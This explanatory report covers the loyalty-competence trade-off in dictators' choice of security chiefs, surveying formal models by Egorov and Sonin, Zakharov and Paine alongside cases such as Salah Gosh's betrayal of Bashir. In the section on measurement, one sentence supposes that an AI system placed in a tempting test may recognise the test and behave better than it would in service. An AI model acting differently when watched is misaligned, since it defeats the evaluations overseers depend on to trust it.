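# The loyalty-competence trade-off in appointing security chiefs

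## Why an able security chief is both needed and feared

The loyalty-competence trade-off is a claim about how dictators choose the people who run their armies, police forces and intelligence services. According to the claim, beyond some point a ruler can get a more able deputy only by accepting a less loyal one, and vice versa. Here, a ruler is the person who holds power and appoints the security chief, with no law to protect their tenure, and a deputy is any subordinate who does security work for the ruler. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of the trade-off. In a recent survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) find it surprising that dictators, almost as a rule, end up badly informed and surrounded by loyal but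 incompetent people. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) reject the claim in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, where they argue that a ruler always does better to hire competent officers and give them fewer resources. A ruler might now hope that capable AI systems will provide ability without the risk of betrayal.

Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's ruler since 1989, faced the choice in February 2018, when he replaced the head of the National Intelligence and Security Service. He picked Salah Gosh, who had run the service until 2009. Bloomberg's *Sudan Reappoints Spy Chief Who Was Once Accused of Plotting Coup* (2018) reports that Bashir had dismissed Gosh as his security adviser in 2011, and that in late 2012 the authorities arrested Gosh and other senior officers, accused them of plotting to overthrow the government, and held Gosh for about eight months.

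Bashir still had reasons to want Gosh back. An austerity budget had set off street protests in January, the ruling party's council had just put off a decision on renominating Bashir for the 2020 election, and relations with Washington had soured. According to analysts consulted for Middle East Eye's *Bashir turns to 'old guard' enforcer to quell rising threats in Sudan*, Gosh had experience relevant to each of these problems. He had helped to crush a breakaway Islamist faction in 2000, and he was the first Sudanese spymaster to work with the CIA. A less able chief might have left Bashir exposed to the protesters and to his rivals in the party. Gosh could deal with both, but he also had the contacts, the skill and possibly the grudge to remove Bashir, and fourteen months later he helped to do so.

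### What the post gives its holder

A security chief finds plots against the ruler, commands armed men, and tells the ruler how serious each threat is. If a 2019 Reuters account based on a dozen well-placed sources is right, Gosh used all three roles against Bashir.

A security chief can talk to the ruler's enemies because finding plots is his job. In early January 2019 Gosh met eight jailed opposition figures at Khartoum's Kobar prison. He told them he had come from Abu Dhabi with a promise of fuel and economic aid, and asked them to support an outline plan for a new political system. Ten days later he returned and visited 26 cells. Few other officials could have made such visits without being reported to the intelligence service.

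A security chief who commands force can withhold it as well as use it. On 6 April protesters set up camp outside the Defense Ministry, close to Bashir's residence, and Gosh's men did nothing to stop them. Gosh then sounded out the defense minister, the army chief of staff and the head of the police, who agreed that Bashir had to go. A chief can also mislead the ruler who relies on his reports. Four sources, one of them present, told Reuters that Gosh went to the palace on the night of 10 April and assured Bashir that his men would contain or crush the camp. Bashir went to bed, and when he woke four hours later, regular soldiers had replaced his palace guards.

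In a similar case in Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema took power in August 2023 from the president he was guarding. He had headed the secret service and then, from 2019, the republican guard, the elite unit responsible for the president's safety (Africanews, *Who is General Oligui Nguema, Gabon's new strongman*, 2023).

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, a general problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The idea is at least as old as Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which warns that a prince cannot trust mercenary captains if they are able, and that they will ruin him in the usual way if they are not. McMahon and Slantchev use this passage as their epigraph.

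Rulers try to escape the dilemma by coup-proofing, which means taking measures that make a coup harder, such as rotating commanders often and giving posts to relatives. McMahon and Slantchev also list parallel armed forces, tight budgets, interference with the chain of command, and recruitment from groups that benefit from the regime. Saddam Hussein drew heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority to staff Iraq's security apparatus. Many of these measures reduce fighting strength. A government can even do without an army, as Costa Rica does, but a dictator with armed enemies can hardly do the same.

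### How often insiders remove dictators

A coup here means an attempt by people inside the regime to remove the ruler and take power. A deputy defects by refusing to defend the ruler against an outside challenge, without trying to take power. Datasets define coups slightly differently. Powell and Thyne, who maintain one of the standard lists, count illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the executive, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts any forced removal by regime insiders, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

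Svolik studied the dictators who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16.

These are shares of forced exits, and they change when the count includes rulers who died naturally or left office according to the rules. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extends Svolik's data to 2012 and covers every autocrat who lost office. Military coups accounted for almost half of these exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but for less than a tenth in the last decade of the data. The share of revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the end of the Cold War. The share of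 coups fell partly because military regimes, where a coup is the usual way of changing the leader, had become much rarer. Svolik's two-thirds is an average over six decades, and the early ones weigh heavily in it.

Coups have come back since then, at least in Africa. The magazine ADF lists nine African countries where soldiers have seized power since 2020, including Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar in late 2025. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has recorded 1,161 coup events worldwide between 1945 and early 2026, some of them against elected governments: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Of the coups actually attempted, slightly more than half succeeded, which gives a ruler good reason to want someone who can catch plotters before they act.

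The split between coups and uprisings also hides how much a ruler facing a crowd depends on deputies. Svolik uses the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, as his example of a popular uprising, but Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 after the army defected, refusing to go on using force against the protesters. Conversely, the generals who removed Bashir acted after four months of protest. In both countries the military decided whether the protesters would win, so the 205 removals by insiders probably understate what a ruler has at stake in choosing its commanders.

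### Loyalty as conduct

Loyalty here means what a deputy does to keep the ruler in power when betrayal is possible. Zakharov (2016) models loyalty this way in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. The subordinate chooses a level of loyalty, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival.

A security chief's affection for a ruler, real or professed, is a poor guarantee of loyalty. When the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Sudanese president Omar al-Bashir's arrest in 2009, his security chief, Salah Gosh, threatened to cut off the hands and slit the throats of anyone who spoke ill of him, but ten years later Gosh helped put Bashir in jail.

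Shared ideology is no more reliable as a sign of loyalty, because a deputy who believes in the regime may conclude that the ruler is bad for it. The men who removed Khrushchev were communists and kept the Communist Party in power.

A deputy who has no opportunity to betray the ruler is hard to tell apart from a loyal one. Svolik describes "established" autocrats, such as the later Stalin, who had gathered so much power that their allies could no longer threaten them. Deputies under such rulers behave well whatever they would prefer. Their good behaviour is very useful to the ruler while it lasts, but it does not show how they would act if the ruler weakened.

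### Competence at what?

Scholars often mean different things by competence, depending on the task they have in mind. One task is judging threats, such as whether a rumour of revolt is serious or an enemy is strong. In Egorov and Sonin's original model, this skill is dangerous because a deputy who has it also knows when treason is to his advantage. Another task is fighting. McMahon and Slantchev define a general's competence by the chance of winning with given resources, and he can use the same skill against a foreign army or the palace guard. In Zakharov's account, the subordinate has a further task separate from protecting the ruler, such as carrying out economic policy.

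A finding about one of these abilities may not apply to the others. A good economist at the finance ministry commands no troops, and the skill needed to run the ministry would be of little use in storming a palace. A gifted tank commander may be unable to tell what the politburo is likely to decide. Gosh seems to have been good at reading threats and dealing with foreign governments, but the record of his last year offers little evidence of whether he could have won a battle.

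### Why a dictator's promises are weak

Economists would describe the ruler as a principal and the deputy as an agent. A principal delegates a job to an agent, who has their own interests and usually knows more about the work. A shop owner who employs a manager, for example, can offer a bonus for good results and dismiss the manager for bad ones, and a court will hold both to the contract. A manager who cheats may steal the takings but does not become the owner. Gehlbach points out that in a dictatorship the agent can try to take the ruler's place.

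Svolik treats it as a basic feature of dictatorship that no court or other independent authority can enforce agreements between the dictator, his allies and the men who do the repressing, and that violence is the final arbiter. Egorov and Sonin add in *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024) that the fewer constraints a ruler faces, the harder it is for him to make a believable commitment. A general who is promised a safe retirement knows that the dictator can change his mind next year.

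Even a ruler who always keeps his word can do so only while he is in power. If he promises a general a reward worth 100 at the end of the year, and the general thinks he has a 90% chance of lasting that long, the promise is worth 90. If riots cut that chance to 30%, the same promise is worth 30. The threat of prison for disloyalty shrinks in the same proportion, since a fallen ruler cannot lock anyone up. Both the reward and the punishment therefore weaken in a crisis, when the ruler most needs the general to stand firm. Paying in advance does not solve the problem, because money the general already has gives him no reason to stay loyal.

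The deputy weighs these promises against an outside option, which is whatever the deputy can expect after leaving or after the ruler falls. Deputies can misjudge that option. Gosh had a seat on the military council that replaced Bashir, but he gave it up two days after the coup under heavy pressure from protesters who hated him.

### The difficulty of measuring either quality

A betrayal can be identified only after it happens, and sometimes not even then. Nobody outside the Sudanese government can say whether Salah Gosh, whom Bashir rehired in 2018, was a proven traitor or had been wrongly accused. The authorities claimed to have a confession from Gosh over the 2012 plot but never revealed what was in it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Salah Gosh and the Survival of Sudan's Old Regime*, and several of the detainees named a different officer as the intended leader. Accounts of Gosh's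 release also conflict, with Bloomberg reporting that the authorities dropped the charges and Middle East Eye reporting that Bashir pardoned him. A researcher would have to guess whether to code Gosh in a dataset as loyal or disloyal before 2018.

Ability is hardly easier to measure, because a chief who quietly stops plots leaves few traces, while one who invents them can point to many arrests. Failure is also ambiguous. An observer could have blamed the protest camp in Khartoum between 6 and 10 April 2019 on an incompetent intelligence service, when its chief had changed sides. A study that scored security chiefs by results alone would record some disloyalty as lack of skill and miss the able candidates whom nervous rulers never appointed.

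No single method overcomes all of these difficulties. Formal models can show what a ruler should do under stated assumptions, but not which assumptions fit a given country. Egorov and Sonin themselves warn that a game between a dictator and a subordinate resembles a real dictatorship about as closely as a game between a principal and an agent resembles a firm. Personnel records, such as those of secret police officers, cover many people, and clerks recorded their backgrounds and careers before anyone knew how things would end. Case histories reveal motive and timing, but writers choose them knowing how they ended. Researchers can place the same AI system in the same tempting position hundreds of times and count how often it disobeys, which no one can do with a general. However, the system may recognise the test and behave better than it would in service.

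## A model in which able deputies can tell when treason will pay

*Dictators and Their Viziers*, which Egorov and Sonin drafted in 2004 and published in 2011, presents the first formal model of the trade-off. A vizier was the chief minister of a Muslim ruler, but here the word means any close deputy. An able vizier can tell when treason would benefit him, so a ruler may deliberately reject the more able candidate, a practice called negative selection.

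### The ruler, the vizier and the enemy

The game has three players: a ruler who wants to stay in power, an enemy who wants to replace him, and a vizier. The enemy may be strong or weak, and the ruler cannot tell which. He hires the vizier to find out and to take countermeasures if needed.

The ruler first chooses how competent a vizier to hire, and sets a wage for loyal service and a punishment for failed treason. The enemy is then strong with probability q. The vizier judges the enemy's strength, and his competence, θ (theta), measures how well he can tell a weak enemy from a strong one. The enemy offers him a bribe that has value only if the ruler falls. Finally, the vizier either acts against the enemy or leaves the ruler exposed.

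The vizier cannot take the throne himself. Gehlbach notes that the danger in this model comes from an outside actor, although Egorov and Sonin call it a model of coups in their survey. In this report's terms, the vizier's treason is a defection.

A vizier who thinks the enemy is strong compares a fairly safe wage with the gamble of betraying the ruler. Betrayal brings him the bribe if the enemy wins and punishment if the ruler survives. He stays loyal as long as the wage is at least the bribe times the chance that the enemy wins, minus the punishment times the chance that the ruler survives.

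Suppose the wage is 3, the bribe 10 and the punishment 20. A mediocre vizier gives the enemy a 60% chance of winning. Treason is then worth 6 minus 8, or −2, which is less than his wage, so he stays loyal. An able vizier sees the same evidence and is 90% sure the enemy will win. Treason is worth 9 minus 2, or 7, to him, so he betrays the ruler. The enemy would have to offer the mediocre vizier more than 18, but anything above 5.6 will buy the able one. The two are equally greedy and equally fond of the ruler, but the able one runs less risk of backing the loser.

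A ruler who cared only about avoiding treason would therefore appoint an incompetent vizier. But a vizier who cannot recognise a weak enemy wastes resources on defending against one, as McMahon and Slantchev explain in summarising the model before they criticise it. A more able vizier wastes less but is less loyal, so the ruler does best with one of intermediate ability.

### How able a vizier the ruler hires

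Egorov and Sonin solve for the competence the ruler chooses, θ*, and the wage he pays, w*:

θ* = 1 − (√(Aq/C) − q)/(1 − q)

w* = ((A + Y)/2) × √(qC/A) − C

Here q is the probability that the enemy is strong, and A, C and Y are fixed sums. C is the cost of countermeasures. A acts as the ruler's stake in keeping power, since a larger A leads him to choose a less able deputy. Y appears only in the wage, where the average of A and Y replaces the bribe that the ruler has to match.

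The formulas are easier to follow in terms of false alarms. If a strong enemy always looks strong to the vizier, and a weak one looks strong with probability 1 − θ, the vizier sees danger with probability q + (1 − q)(1 − θ). (*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a 2023 version of Egorov and Sonin's later model, uses a signal of this kind.) At the competence θ that the ruler chooses, this probability equals √(Aq/C). The chance that the danger is real, given that the vizier sees it, is √(qC/A), which is the term that multiplies the bribe in the wage formula. The ruler's choice of θ therefore determines how often the vizier is wrongly alarmed and how much he can trust his own alarm.

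With A = 1, C = 0.8, Y = 2 and a 0.6 probability that the enemy is strong, the ruler picks a vizier of competence 0.33 and pays him 0.24. This vizier sees danger 87% of the time and is right in 69% of those cases. If the probability of a strong enemy rises to 0.7, competence falls to 0.22 and the wage rises to 0.32. Loyalty costs more even though the new vizier is less competent, because strong enemies are now so common that he is right in 75% of the cases where he sees danger.

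A higher stake has a similar effect on competence. With q back at 0.6, raising A from 1 to 1.1 cuts θ* from 0.33 to 0.23, so a ruler with 10% more to lose chooses a vizier who is nearly a third less able.

### A flaw in the published set-up

The two formulas cannot both hold under the paper's assumptions. Competence cannot be negative, so the formula for θ* requires q to be at most C/A. The wage w* is non-negative only if q is at least 4AC/(A + Y)². Both conditions can be met only if Y is at least A, but the paper's Assumption 1 puts Y below A, and its proof that the solution is unique depends on that assumption.

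The example above works because it violates the assumption, with Y at 2 and A at 1. If Y were 0.5, the formula would give a wage of −0.28, meaning the vizier would pay the ruler for the job.

Dropping the assumption does not change the directions of the results for competence, because Y does not appear in that formula. Competence, θ*, still falls when A rises and rises when C rises. It also falls when q rises, provided that A is at least as large as C, meaning that the stake is worth the cost of defending it. The model is a less reliable guide to what a ruler will pay, because the effect of a higher stake on the wage depends on Y. When Y is larger than A, a higher stake lowers the wage slightly (from 0.24 to 0.22 in the example), and when Y is smaller than A, it raises the wage.

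In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin calls this a toy model, like the ones physics teachers use to show the parts of an atom. He says such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often no good for exact forecasts.

### Punishment and succession

Threatening harsher punishment for failed treason does little to deter an able vizier who is nearly certain that the ruler will fall. In the 2011 paper, harsh punishment also drives able applicants away, since anyone who takes the post accepts some risk of suffering it.

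The ruler would sometimes do better to promise a milder penalty for treason, because this would attract better people. But applicants would not believe the promise, since a ruler who has just survived a plot has every reason to kill the plotter. Egorov and Sonin offer this as one reason why democracies tend to have more talented people in government. The law ensures that a minister who schemes against a prime minister and fails loses only his job.

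The paper also extends the game over many periods, which introduces the problem of succession. A ruler who can expect a quiet retirement has less to lose than one who expects his successor to kill him, so he can risk appointing an abler vizier. Sonin writes in The Moscow Times that a leader favours loyalty more when his hold on power is weaker and when he is more afraid of what will happen to him after he loses it. His example is Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional military leaders with old comrades from the founding of the Nazi Party.

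He applied the same reasoning to Russia, where he saw election commissioners without basic statistical skills and an education official with a plagiarised dissertation. He also noticed that several ministers had spoken out against a bill while the deputies in parliament kept quiet. He argued that ministers have real responsibilities, so a ruler cannot risk appointing one who is too loyal and too incompetent. This is the effect of C in the formula, since the ruler chooses more able people for posts where mistakes do more damage.

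### A second version of the choice

A later model, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), keeps the central idea but changes much of the setup. The deputy is now called a lieutenant, and his only task is to tell the ruler whether the regime is vulnerable. The ruler then chooses between a safe policy, which costs C, and a risky one, which costs nothing. He loses power only if the regime is vulnerable and he picks the risky policy.

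Competence is now the probability that the lieutenant's information is correct, and it ranges from one half (a coin toss) to one. He can mistake danger for safety or safety for danger. He commits treason when he sees that the ruler is in danger but tells him that all is well, as Salah Gosh did with Bashir just before the coup.

The lieutenant receives a wage w if he reports honestly and the ruler survives, and a punishment π if he lies and the ruler survives. If the ruler falls, the opposition gives him a reward R. This reward is the lieutenant's outside option. Its size differs from one lieutenant to another, and the ruler cannot observe it. A lieutenant who sees danger stays loyal as long as R is no higher than

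R*(θ) = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ)] × (w + π)

The second term is the premium that the opposition must pay because the lieutenant may be wrong. It shrinks as θ rises and reaches zero at θ = 1, where the punishment no longer affects the reward he requires. A lieutenant with perfect information lies only when he knows that the ruler will fall, so he never expects to be punished, and any reward above his wage is enough to bribe him.

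The ruler can now fall because an able lieutenant sees the danger and lies about it, or because a less able one misses it. An example with invented numbers shows how the two risks combine. The ruler is vulnerable half the time, the wage is 1, the punishment is 4, and the possible rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2, so small rewards are common and large ones are rare.

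| Competence θ | Reward needed to buy him | Chance he stays loyal on seeing danger | Chance the ruler falls | Chance the ruler pays for the safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 95% | 26% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 79% | 22% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 54% | 26% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 39% | 30% | 20% |

The ruler is safest with a lieutenant whose competence is about 0.7. Honest mistakes do more harm than treason below that level and less harm above it. The lieutenant with perfect information is the most dangerous of the four. If nobody could bribe that lieutenant, the ruler would never fall, and a ruler might hope that an AI system would be both perfectly informed and impossible to bribe.

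Abler lieutenants still save money, because the ruler pays for the safe policy less often. His best choice is therefore above 0.7, but it falls as he has more to lose. If the difference between keeping and losing power is worth 2.1 times the cost of the safe policy, his best choice is about 0.88, and at 2.8 times it is about 0.83. Beyond about 2.9 times, he does best to hire nobody and pay for the safe policy every time.

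Egorov and Sonin prove that, if the ruler wants a lieutenant at all, higher stakes always mean a less able one and costlier precautions always mean a more able one. They do not prove that the effect is large, and with these numbers it is small. In the 2011 formula, by contrast, a 10% rise in the stake removed almost a third of the vizier's competence. The size of the effect depends on the rewards that lieutenants might get from the opposition, and an outsider can hardly measure those rewards.

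Because real rulers consult more than one person, Egorov and Sonin consider a council of two, whose members receive separate information and decide separately whether to lie. Each has to worry that the other will stay loyal and spoil the plot, so it takes a larger reward to turn either of them, and the ruler can safely appoint abler people. This argument requires the ruler to relax only when both members reassure him, but under the rule stated in the paper, he relaxes when either one does. A single liar can then deceive him, so the council loses its protective effect.

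### How repression raises the stakes

So far the stakes have been taken as given. The main purpose of the later model is to explain where they come from. In it, rulers raise the stakes through their own repression. After every struggle for power, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution brings him some peace, because a new challenger may not appear at once, but it also gives him a permanent reputation for killing rivals.

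If a ruler with that reputation is overthrown, a successor who spares him risks being executed if he returns to power. Even a successor who has never killed anyone will therefore execute him, unless the old ruler is likely to die soon anyway. Because defeat now means death, the ruler moves towards loyal and less able lieutenants. More executions do him no further harm, since his reputation is already gone, so he always carries them out.

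Egorov and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy, in which repression and bad judgment reinforce each other. The ruler behaves rationally at each step. He represses to reduce the number of challengers. Because repression has made defeat fatal, he then picks safe subordinates, which leaves him poorly informed.

The same country could settle into a different pattern. If everyone expects losers to be killed whatever their record, a ruler gains nothing by sparing them, so every winner kills. This outcome is always possible. For some values of the model's parameters, winners may instead spare losers because they expect the same treatment when they lose power. Peace is easier to sustain when rulers greatly fear execution and when repression does little to prevent new challenges. A run of peaceful changes of power can also end when one winner decides to kill.

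By the theorem, lieutenants on the peaceful path are at least as able as those on the other paths, and possibly just equally able. Less obviously, where rulers do repress, more effective repression leads to less able lieutenants. Effective repression makes power more secure and so more valuable, which gives the ruler more to lose.

Egorov and Sonin cite nineteenth-century Mexico as evidence that losers sometimes survive and return. There, 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once, and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. Their later examples include Deng Xiaoping in China and Władysław Gomułka in Poland, who both fell from favour and later rose to the top. These cases show that the stakes were sometimes low, but not that Santa Anna or his rivals appointed better people because of it, which is the part of the theory that needs testing.

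### Does the theory explain the invasion of Ukraine?

The later paper's title presents it as an explanation of Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Egorov and Sonin write that Putin came to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. In their account, before the invasion he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported it. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, an article about the paper, similarly describes decisions being left to a few people around Putin who behaved like yes-men.

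The facts fit the story, but the model needs an extra assumption to explain them. Its lieutenant judges whether the ruler is vulnerable at home. The men around Putin misjudged a foreign country, and nobody suggests that they did so to bring him down. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the disasters they list, from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War onwards, came from advisers who failed to warn the ruler and had nothing to do with treason. For the theory to cover such cases, a man chosen for being a poor judge of plots must also be a poor judge of wars, which is plausible but does not follow from the mathematics.

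Many scholars instead attribute dictators' bad decisions to the power they gather over time, which eventually leaves nobody able to block them. Such a ruler could have excellent advisers and ignore them. Egorov and Sonin present their theory as a complement to this one. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, since a bad decision looks much the same whether the advice was poor or was ignored. The report that Putin disregarded his experts arguably fits the explanation based on unchecked power better.

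Francisco Franco's Spain seems at first to contradict the theory. Franco brought in competent economic reformers between 1957 and 1959, some two decades into his rule, when the theory suggests he should have been surrounding himself with loyal mediocrities. Egorov and Sonin reply that repression had fallen drastically before the reforms, so the stakes had fallen too. Their reply is consistent with the model, but it means that the theory makes no prediction from a ruler's years in office alone, so anyone testing it has to measure repression separately.

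In the 2023 version, Egorov and Sonin wrote that the war would very probably bring down Putin's regime. In the 2026 version, they dropped that forecast and wrote that the exact outcome cannot yet be known. The model did not depend on the forecast, since a ruler with poor advisers makes mistakes more often but may survive any one of them.

### Judging the enemy and beating him

McMahon and Slantchev accept an important assumption of the 2011 model, that a deputy knows more about the threat than the ruler does. They find it more plausible than the idea, which they attribute to Svolik, that the army knows less than the ruler. But they reject the model's definition of competence. Egorov and Sonin's competent vizier is good at judging the enemy's strength, but this ability does not affect whether he can defeat the enemy once he decides to fight.

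In the 2011 model, a dull vizier wastes money on needless countermeasures, and the ruler accepts the waste in return for loyalty. The objection matters because if a dull vizier is also more likely to lose the battle, the ruler risks his throne by hiring him, and the saving on wages looks much less attractive. McMahon and Slantchev build their own model on this second kind of competence.

The later model partly addresses the objection. In it, an incompetent lieutenant can bring the ruler down by honestly missing a danger, so the harm from incompetence is not only financial, and the trade-off still holds. But competence still affects only how well the lieutenant judges danger. Once the ruler chooses the safe policy, it always works, whoever carries it out.

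How much this matters depends on the post. The head of an intelligence service mainly judges threats, so Egorov and Sonin's definition of competence comes close to describing his job. A general also has to win battles, and a ruler who appoints a poor one can be overthrown by an enemy even if everyone recognized the threat in advance.

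## Models in which the deputy outlasts or replaces the ruler

An able vizier in Egorov and Sonin's models betrays the ruler because he can see that the ruler is about to fall. Able deputies may also be dangerous simply because they can do well without the ruler. Separate formal models cover the good finance minister who can hope to work for the next ruler, the professional army that can serve a new government, and the talented general who may be able to take power himself.

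### Deputies whom the next ruler would rehire

The game in Zakharov's 2016 paper runs over many periods. At the start of each one, the dictator hires a subordinate who is either competent or incompetent at a task such as running economic policy. The subordinate also chooses how loyal to be. His loyalty determines the dictator's chance of surviving the period, and his competence affects only the task. If the dictator falls, a new one takes over and may hire someone who was out of work under the old one.

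The main result is that less competent subordinates are more loyal because they have worse outside options, not because they are fonder of the ruler. Suppose that two deputies each earn 1, and that the next ruler would rehire the able one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1. If the ruler fell, the able deputy would expect to lose 0.4 and the less able one 0.9, so the able deputy has less than half as much reason to prevent it.

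Suppose the ruler survives a year with probability 0.5 if the deputy makes no effort to protect him, and with probability 1 if the deputy makes full effort. Effort e, from 0 to 1, reduces the deputy's payoff by e²/4. A deputy looking one year ahead then chooses e equal to what he stands to lose if the ruler falls. With the able deputy, the ruler survives each year with probability 0.7 and lasts a little over 3 years on average. With the less able one, the probability is 0.95 and the average is 20 years.

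A pay rise would make both deputies work harder but would not remove the difference between them. If the ruler doubled both salaries and the next ruler went on paying 1, the losses would be 1.4 and 1.9, still 0.5 apart. If the next ruler matched the rise, the losses would be 0.8 and 1.8, and the gap would widen to 1.

The ruler has to decide whether better performance is worth a shorter reign. Zakharov finds that rulers who care more about economic performance hire abler people and have shorter tenures, and that rulers who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often. In the example, office is worth 1 a year to the ruler, and the able deputy's work adds to that. A ruler who values next year at half of this year will hire the able deputy if the deputy adds more than 0.24 a year, but a ruler who values next year at 90% of this year will require more than 1.55, which would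 more than double the value of office.

In this model, the rulers who last are often those who accept poor performance in return for loyalty. Long tenures therefore do not go with better economic results, although one might expect a dictator who plans to stay for decades to govern better than one who takes what he can and leaves. Zakharov says this matches what observers of dictatorships find.

The argument works only if some future rulers will want able deputies. If every ruler hired only incompetent ones, an able deputy could not expect another job and would have good reason to protect his current ruler. Rulers would then do well to hire him. The trade-off is therefore strongest where rulers differ and a cautious dictator must worry that the next one will value talent.

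A ruler can also make a deputy more loyal by leaving him with worse alternatives. For example, no successor may dare to employ a police chief who has publicly tortured people in the ruler's name.

This mechanism can operate alongside the information-based one. In their 2026 model, Egorov and Sonin assume that a lieutenant's ties to the opposition are unrelated to his ability. They note that the trade-off would be stronger if abler lieutenants had closer ties. Able deputies in Zakharov's model are in much the same position, since they can expect more from the next ruler.

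The model fits a finance minister better than a security chief. In the model, the subordinate has one task that requires skill and another, protecting the ruler, that requires only willingness. But a security chief needs skill to protect the ruler. A skilled chief who makes half an effort might uncover more plots than a devoted but incompetent one, and the model doesn't allow for this.

An able appointee may lengthen a ruler's tenure even in an economic post. Zakharov (2018), in *Resource curse in autocracies*, studies a dictator who divides a budget between the economy and his own security. He notes that a dictator can use a competent appointee to make the regime more secure without giving up much growth. The appointee in effect enlarges the budget, and the dictator does not have to spend the gain on the economy. With the functions that Zakharov plots and a benefit from office of 3, a ruler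 with a budget of 1 spends all of it on the economy, while a ruler with a budget of 1.5 spends about 0.13 on the economy and the rest on security. No subordinate in this later model chooses whether to be loyal, so it does not refute the earlier one. But it gives a reason why the link between able ministers and short tenures might not appear in the data.

### Armies that expect to survive a change of regime

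Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to whole armies. In earlier theories, dictators put coup-proofing first unless they expect a strong threat from outside the regime, in which case they put competence first. Paine argues that these theories leave out defection. A competent army with no wish to seize power might still be useless to the ruler, because it can stand aside and serve whoever wins.

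The players are a ruler, an army and a movement of outsiders, which may be a rebellion or a mass protest. The ruler first chooses between a competent army and a personalist one, whose members owe their positions to him. Chance then determines how much the army values keeping him in power. Finally, the army fights for him, defects to the outsiders, or attempts a coup. A competent army is more likely to beat the outsiders if it fights, but it can expect something from the outsiders if they take over, whereas a personalist army can expect nothing.

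Paine's *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* gives the conditions under which a competent army stays loyal. Let S be what the ruler's survival is worth to the army, T what the army gets if it lets the outsiders in, and p its chance of beating them. If it fights and loses, it gets only a fraction γ (gamma) of T. Ruling the country itself would be worth 1. A coup succeeds with probability α (alpha), after which the army still has to beat the outsiders. The army prefers fighting for the ruler to defecting if

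S ≥ T × [(1 − γ)/p + γ]

and it prefers fighting for him to a coup if

S ≥ α + (1 − α) × γ × T

The first condition is hard to meet when T is large, because an army that expects good treatment from the outsiders must value the ruler highly before it will risk a battle. It also becomes harder to meet as the outsiders grow stronger and p falls, so the army is most tempted to stand aside when the ruler most needs it. With T at 0.8 and γ at 0.5, the army defects unless S is at least 0.9 if its chance of winning is 80%, or at least 1.4 if its chance is 40%.

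If the outsiders would destroy the army along with the rest of the regime, T is close to zero and the first condition holds almost automatically. Therefore, only a radical movement that threatens all regime elites makes a competent army loyal. The officers then have no future under the new government, like the ruler's relatives and cronies.

A personalist army is in this position whoever the outsiders are. Its T is zero, so it never defects, and the second condition reduces to S ≥ α. A competent army can approach but not exceed this level of loyalty.

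The ruler compares the two armies by multiplying each one's chance of staying loyal by its chance of winning. According to Paine, the ruler chooses the competent army only if T is below a cutoff and the actual outsiders are strong enough. The cutoff depends on how the two armies would do against the strongest possible outsiders. Against weak outsiders, either army will win, so the competent army has no advantage to make up for its lower loyalty.

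The table below uses invented numbers to show how T changes the result. The outsiders are strong. A competent army beats them 80% of the time and a personalist one 60%. A coup succeeds with probability 0.4, γ is 0.5, and S is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2.

| What a competent army gets from the outsiders (T) | Army the ruler chooses | Chance of a coup attempt | Chance of defection | Chance the ruler survives |
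|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Competent | 20% | 0% | 64% |
| 0.2 | Competent | 23% | 0% | 62% |
| 0.6 | Competent | 0% | 34% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Personalist | 20% | 0% | 48% |

If the competent army betrays the ruler, it prefers a coup until T passes about 0.48 and defection after that. The ruler switches to the weaker army when T reaches about 0.71. If he kept the competent army at T = 0.8, it would defect 45% of the time and he would have a 44% chance of surviving. The weaker army protects him better because it is more likely to fight.

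The risk of a coup rises a little at first, drops to zero when defection becomes more attractive, and then jumps back to 20% when the ruler switches to the personalist army. If we counted only coups, the ruler in the third row would look safer than the one in the first, even though he is more likely to fall.

The strength of the outsiders also matters, because a radical movement makes the ruler want competent officers only if it is also dangerous. Suppose T is 0.2 but the movement is weak, so that the competent army would win 99% of the time and the personalist army 98%, and a coup would succeed with probability 0.6. The ruler survives 67% of the time with the competent army and 69% with the personalist one, so he now chooses the personalist army.

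Paine also solves a version in which coups are impossible. With the numbers above, removing the coup threat makes rulers less willing to have competent armies, and the cutoff for T falls from 0.71 to 0.44. This happens because a personalist army that cannot stage a coup is perfectly loyal, while a competent one can still defect. In this model, then, the main objection to competent armies is the risk that they defect rather than the risk of a coup.

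Paine's earlier version, *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, draws the stronger conclusion that threats from non-revolutionary movements create no trade-off between loyalty and efficiency. The personalist army has so much more reason to fight that it represses these movements more effectively than the professional army would. Only revolutionary threats force the ruler to choose between loyalty and efficiency, and choosing the professional army then makes a coup more likely.

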